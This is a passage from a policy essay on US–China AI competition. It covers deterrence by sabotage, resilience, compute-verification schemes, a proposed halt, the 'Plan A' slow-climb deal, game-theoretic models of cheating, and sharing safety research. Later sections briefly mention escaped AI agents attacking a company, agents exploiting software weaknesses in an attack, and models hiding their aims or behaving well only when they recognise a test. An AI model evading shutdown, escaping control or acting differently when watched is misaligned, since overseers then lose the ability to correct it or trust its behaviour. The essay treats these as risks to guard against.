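The last requirement is that a limited attack stays limited. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that nuclear war was a greater risk than American domination, and a threat they would be afraid to carry out won't deter anyone. Delaney thinks China's leaders could show they were serious by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate.

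Small attacks are easier to get away with, but Mueller notes that they may achieve less. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not the victim can identify the attacker. But identification matters a great deal for escalation, because training runs sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a government that expected sabotage might blame its rival for an accident. Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia.

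Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that such dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whatever doctrine states adopt. They are right that a frightened government could attack even if no one had written a strategy for it, and agreed warnings would be better than none. But MAIM also involves choices governments could make differently, such as whether to leave data centres exposed.

Delaney has roughly estimated how likely the whole theory is to hold. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give a probability of about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, and raising each to 80% would double the result. Still, a 25% chance is far too low for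 a country to rely on sabotage to keep it safe, though a country planning to win first could not ignore it.

### Making second place survivable

Several RAND researchers would rather make countries less afraid of losing. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to be much better at some things than others, so there would be no single moment when one country could take over. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, such as protecting infrastructure and preparing people for AI-assisted attacks.

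Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also see the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as dangerous in itself. They want the American AI industry to be robust enough to ride out an attack, so that a rival would gain little by attacking. A July 2026 RAND paper adds that a country that loses the race to advanced AI might later pull ahead if it handles AI accidents better.

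This approach contradicts MAIM on whether AI projects should be easy to attack. The answer depends mostly on whether any side can gain a decisive advantage. If none can, protecting projects well removes the temptation to strike and eases tensions, but otherwise the same protection looks like preparation for a takeover. Mueller acknowledges that a country can't maximise both the protection that deters attacks and the vulnerability that reassures rivals.

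Resilience could also help with alignment indirectly, because competitors in the 2013 race model take more care when losing seems less terrible. But resilience doesn't make anyone slow down, and an AI system spread over many hardened sites would be harder for its own government to shut down if something went wrong.

### What the winner would do

If the advantage proved decisive, everyone else would depend on the winner's restraint. Fearon thinks that people who really expect almost unlimited power from AI shouldn't want to race for it, because no safeguards would be strong enough for them to trust even their own government with it. Aschenbrenner had more faith in American institutions, which have survived for more than two centuries and limit what a president can do, but they have never had to restrain a president who had an obedient superintelligence.

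To reduce this danger, Amodei wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with judges able to switch them off. He would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans and give anyone facing legal action by the government a right to AI as capable as the government's own. These are good protections for citizens, but he proposes much less for people outside the coalition, whose main protection would be the chance to join it.

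A winner might leave its rivals alone out of self-interest. Delaney notes that confronting China would distract the United States from rapid economic growth, give up the gains from trade and perhaps put American cities at risk. These reasons are reassuring as long as the winner's advantage is decisive but not overwhelming. If the advantage kept growing, the winner would have less to lose by attacking, and other countries could not hold it to its earlier promises.

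Allies might restrain the United States. Mueller suggests that even an AI project that excluded China could reassure Beijing somewhat if America's partners seemed likely to moderate it. To do so, the partners would need some power to block American decisions. Amodei's coalition leaves each country with full authority over its own affairs, so Japan or the Netherlands could object to how the United States used its AI but could not veto that use.

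## Agreements between rivals who stay in power

The United States and China could also agree to restrain their AI development while both remain great powers. Such an agreement has to define what it limits, let each side check the other's compliance, and make cheating not worth the risk.

Governments would most like to limit dangerous abilities, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Most proposals therefore limit computing power, which inspectors can count. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

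To verify compliance with an agreement, inspectors have to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners say, and intelligence agencies have to look for undeclared ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. AI in weapons and mobile devices would be much harder to check.

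*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes how inspectors could check a declared data centre without reading everything in it. They would tap every cable connecting the data centre to the outside world and record hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. An auditor could later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which a special facility would check while keeping it private. This should stop a developer from secretly training a model in a declared data centre and sending it out through the cables. Hashes can't detect signals hidden in the traffic, so a separate device would remove them.

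An undeclared data centre has no taps, but satellite images can help to find a large one. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on what companies publish about their sites.

### A halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a halt that could last for decades. They expect companies to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it.

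The draft agreement prohibits training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twenty times that many. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need permission and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller training runs are unrestricted, and people can keep using existing models. The draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

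To enforce this, member countries would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only about a week to pass the lower one, so the rule does little to stop small secret training runs.

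Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could do in four weeks what takes two years today. The draft therefore bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, encouraging whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

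The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that could later admit other countries. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it. They could respond to a dangerous project with sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt it in other ways. The halt might end once alignment researchers had had years of success and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't want this yet, so they suggest that each side start by being open about its AI work and that limits be added later.

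### A slow climb

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an alternative called Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it, in this case until 2040, so that the world is ready.

Plan A starts with a deal in 2029. The United States and China declare their computing power, stop training new models for a while, and take joint control of where new chips go. Each country then moves nearly all its chips to data centres the other can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan, says the project expects the two countries to find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment needs another year or two of development.

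When training resumes, companies have to publish their algorithms and training methods, but not their customers' conversations or the models themselves. Each government regulates its own companies and can see what the other country's companies are doing. Both countries raise the limit on AI capability at the same pace until the mid-2030s, when they pause at about the level of the best human experts. AIs at that level then spend several years working on alignment inside guarded data centres, while people and other companies' AIs watch them.

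Plan A is vague about how the two governments would settle a disagreement. *A short summary of AI 2040* says that if one dislikes a piece of research, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the rules get made, while *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real decision procedures. The gap is serious because somebody has to decide how fast the ceiling rises, and the country that is behind may well want a different speed.

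The two designs also differ on whether to stop completely. The AI Futures Project thinks a complete halt could well collapse within a decade or so and lead back to a race, and it expects more capable AI to help solve alignment. Scher and colleagues call relying on such help an irresponsible gamble, because any AI capable enough to solve alignment may already be dangerous. The AI Futures Project accepts that a halt is better if the deal is stable and more capable AI would either help little or add too much risk.

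In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. The project gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

Plan A also has countries build many more data centres during the deal. If the deal broke down, they would race again with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. To guard against this, the plan proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival's army could quickly seize them. The owner would destroy its chips rather than let the rival seize them. This seems fragile, since a government planning to break the deal could choose when to do so and protect its chips first. One of the plan's authors accepts that building so many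 data centres makes sense only if both the monitoring and the destruction are reliable.

### How long cheating stays a bad bet

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks when two countries that are both tempted to cheat would still keep an agreement. In the main example, one country is six months behind the other when both pause. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, and a race is worth 1. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if the other finds out too late. If the other finds out in time, it resumes racing and the cheater gets only 1.

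Let *q* be the chance that cheating is discovered in time. Cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which falls to 2.5 when *q* is about 32%. Monitoring therefore doesn't have to be nearly perfect to deter a calculating government, though at that level one that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Cheating is discovered in time if the follower hasn't yet caught up with the paused leader. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months, twice the follower's lag, because 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as it gets closer. Neither country will spend more resources on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

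Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the example. A secret project that starts later has the same distance to cover but more chips to do it with. Inspectors then have less time to find it, so they have to look harder:

| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
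| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 after 18.9 months. Inspectors could still do enough monitoring after that, but it would cost each country more than the agreement is worth.

Plan A's last pause would run for five years, so it would need better terms than these. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going for almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its own research after an alarm, the agreement can last only about 11 months. If computing power stopped growing, the time to respond would stop shrinking. That is a reason to limit how many chips countries make as well as how they use them, but Plan A does the opposite.

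Rivals find it harder to reach an agreement when they are evenly matched. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two could then agree only if monitoring were cheaper. Selling China more advanced chips might make talks friendlier but the resulting deal harder to police.

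The mechanism is much more reliable than the number of months, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides the most important of them. Gan also tries the higher risks from the rest of the model, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With those risks, nobody would at first believe a threat to restart, because racing would be worse than letting the rival get ahead. The agreement works only between about the sixth and tenth months. If the risk from a race is 28%, the agreement fails almost immediately, because it prevents too little harm to justify the monitoring.

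In Gan's simulation, a 12-month joint pause with continued safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7%. These figures apply if, once one country finishes, the other's AI is no longer a danger. If it is still a danger, a 24-month pause cuts the risk only from 99% to 79%.

### Options that can disappear before anyone signs

Governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it afterwards takes only a handful. Governments therefore have to watch large data centres to prevent dangerous training, but once a dangerous model exists, they have to watch everyone who owns a few good chips.

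Deleting the model doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how to prove to another country that no copy remains. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and even the best open models take up only about a terabyte.

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, sorts these changes by how easily governments could reverse them. A government that refuses inspections could later accept them. Collecting chips from thousands of small owners would be difficult, and taking back a published algorithm or a released model would be almost impossible. Nobody knows how many untracked chips or how much algorithmic progress would be too much.

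Barnett's argument mainly supports preparing early, while Gan's mainly supports making monitoring cheap and responses quick. Some preparation would help even a government that never wants a halt. Barnett suggests counting chips, fitting new ones with devices that report their location, and renting computing power to small customers instead of selling them chips.

Barnett would also keep chipmaking in a few places. That is already getting harder, since Meituan trained a strong model entirely on Chinese chips. But a chip factory in China would at least be in a country that had signed the agreement.

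### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported that month. If, for example, escaped AI agents attacked a Chinese company from American servers, Beijing could use the channel to ask whether the attack was an accident before deciding how to respond.

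Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two sides described the talks differently. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

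"Guardrails" could mean limits on what companies build, but "human control" could mean only that each government commands its own AI, which is intent alignment. Two governments could promise that while racing as fast as possible. Neither government announced a limit on training, a count of chips, inspections or penalties for cheating. IFP, the think tank that found the employees' letter too vague, wants the US government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. That would be a modest start, but it would give the two governments something to check.

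### Hidden chips and better algorithms

China already has many chips that American officials can't account for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

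One branch of Plan A's scenario gives a secret project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips. But many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres rather than hidden. An agreement could encourage China to declare them by promising not to punish anyone for the smuggling.

The scenario also has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide by 2029, with roughly half of them doing AI research. A secret project would then have 0.5% of the open projects' computing power. This is the best argument for advancing AI slowly instead of halting, because a secret project would have to overtake open projects that keep improving, whereas under a halt it would only have to pass a fixed level of capability.

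Better algorithms are a greater threat to both designs. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the top of that range, one year of progress would let 16 chips do in about 12 days what had taken them two years. MIRI's research ban is meant to prevent this, but interviewing scientists won't help if AI does the research. Amodei says AI already helps build its successors, so the ban might have to cover how companies use existing models.

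Plan A is meant to steer companies towards improvements that need more chips, because those are harder for a secret project to copy. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought publishing research would undermine this aim, since someone would probably discover and publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict such knowledge to researchers with security clearance, with Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader replied that both governments would then know the method and could use it in secret. Secrecy would keep the method from terrorists and small companies, but it wouldn't make the two governments trust each other.

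### What each side would give up

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the lead. Plan A gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which should attract Beijing but could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Terms that preserved a decisive American advantage would have the same problem as the Baruch Plan, since Beijing would see them as containment. Better inspection equipment can't resolve this conflict, which becomes easier to settle only if both governments fear losing control of AI about as much as they fear coming second.

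Barnett warns that states may also refuse to let a rival into military data centres. Power records and satellite images could provide some reassurance from outside. The only drawback of monitoring in Gan's model is the resources it uses, so a government that highly values military secrecy would give up on an agreement sooner than the model predicts.

Kokotajlo compares the cooperation needed to that of the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff planned together constantly while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. As that alliance showed, cooperation doesn't require much trust. But those governments had a common enemy whose armies everyone could see, whereas many officials still doubt that superintelligence is close.

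Plan A predicts strong opposition from the leading American AI companies. Some of their leaders now support pacing, though Amodei wants to keep the American lead, which Plan A would give up. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would also slow China. Gan's example uses the same assumption, but the follower still catches up after 12 months if the leader stops completely.

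Many people also object that tracking chips would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to this objection. The objection is weak as long as the rules apply only to equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. It is much stronger against a ban on research, which would require governments to question scientists about their ideas.

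Weaker countries would have little say in either design. MIRI's council starts with two members, and countries that stay out lose access to AI chips. Under Plan A, other countries get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Canada and Mongolia would host data centres because they couldn't stop a neighbouring great power from invading.

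Supporters can fairly answer that a catastrophe would hurt these countries too and that a deal among two hundred governments might come too late. The middle powers that supply the chip industry could still bargain for a vote, because neither design can track new chips without their help.

### Safety research that rivals can share

Rivals can share safety research without agreeing on speed, but Gan's model suggests that sharing helps much more when one of them slows down. Suppose each country's AI stays dangerous until that country's own project is complete. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress in a full-speed race, the risk falls only from 99% to 94%. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the same sharing cuts the risk from 94% to 47%.

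Sharing can also make an agreement last longer. If both countries have to do the same safety research during a pause, the limit in Gan's main example rises from 18.9 months to 25.5, because a safer agreement is worth more to both. Gan assumes that safety research doesn't make AI more capable, but training on human feedback was safety research that did, so the choice of research topics matters.

Verification tools are probably the easiest to share. A device that records the traffic leaving a data centre doesn't improve anyone's weapons, and both governments need to understand how it works before they will rely on it. Each could test the other's version by trying to break it.

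Reports of AI misbehaviour are nearly as safe to share. OpenAI could tell Chinese developers what warning signs came before the Hugging Face attack without revealing the software weaknesses its agents exploited. Researchers could share ways to tell whether a model is hiding its aims or behaving well only because it recognises a test. Tests for dangerous skills, such as designing a pathogen, need more care. Governments could agree on how to run them and what score should cause alarm, but sharing the questions and answers might teach someone the skill.

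Governments would find it harder to decide whether to share methods for controlling AI, because these would make a rival's military AI more dependable but also less likely to start a war by accident. The United States told the Soviet Union about its nuclear locks to reduce the risk of accidental war. Governments could ask whether a method also makes the AI more capable. New training methods often do, so they are riskier to share than guarded data centres or systems that interrupt a misbehaving AI, which mostly just prevent unwanted actions. A government would also want to keep secret any ways to defeat a particular model's safeguards, since an enemy could use them in an attack.
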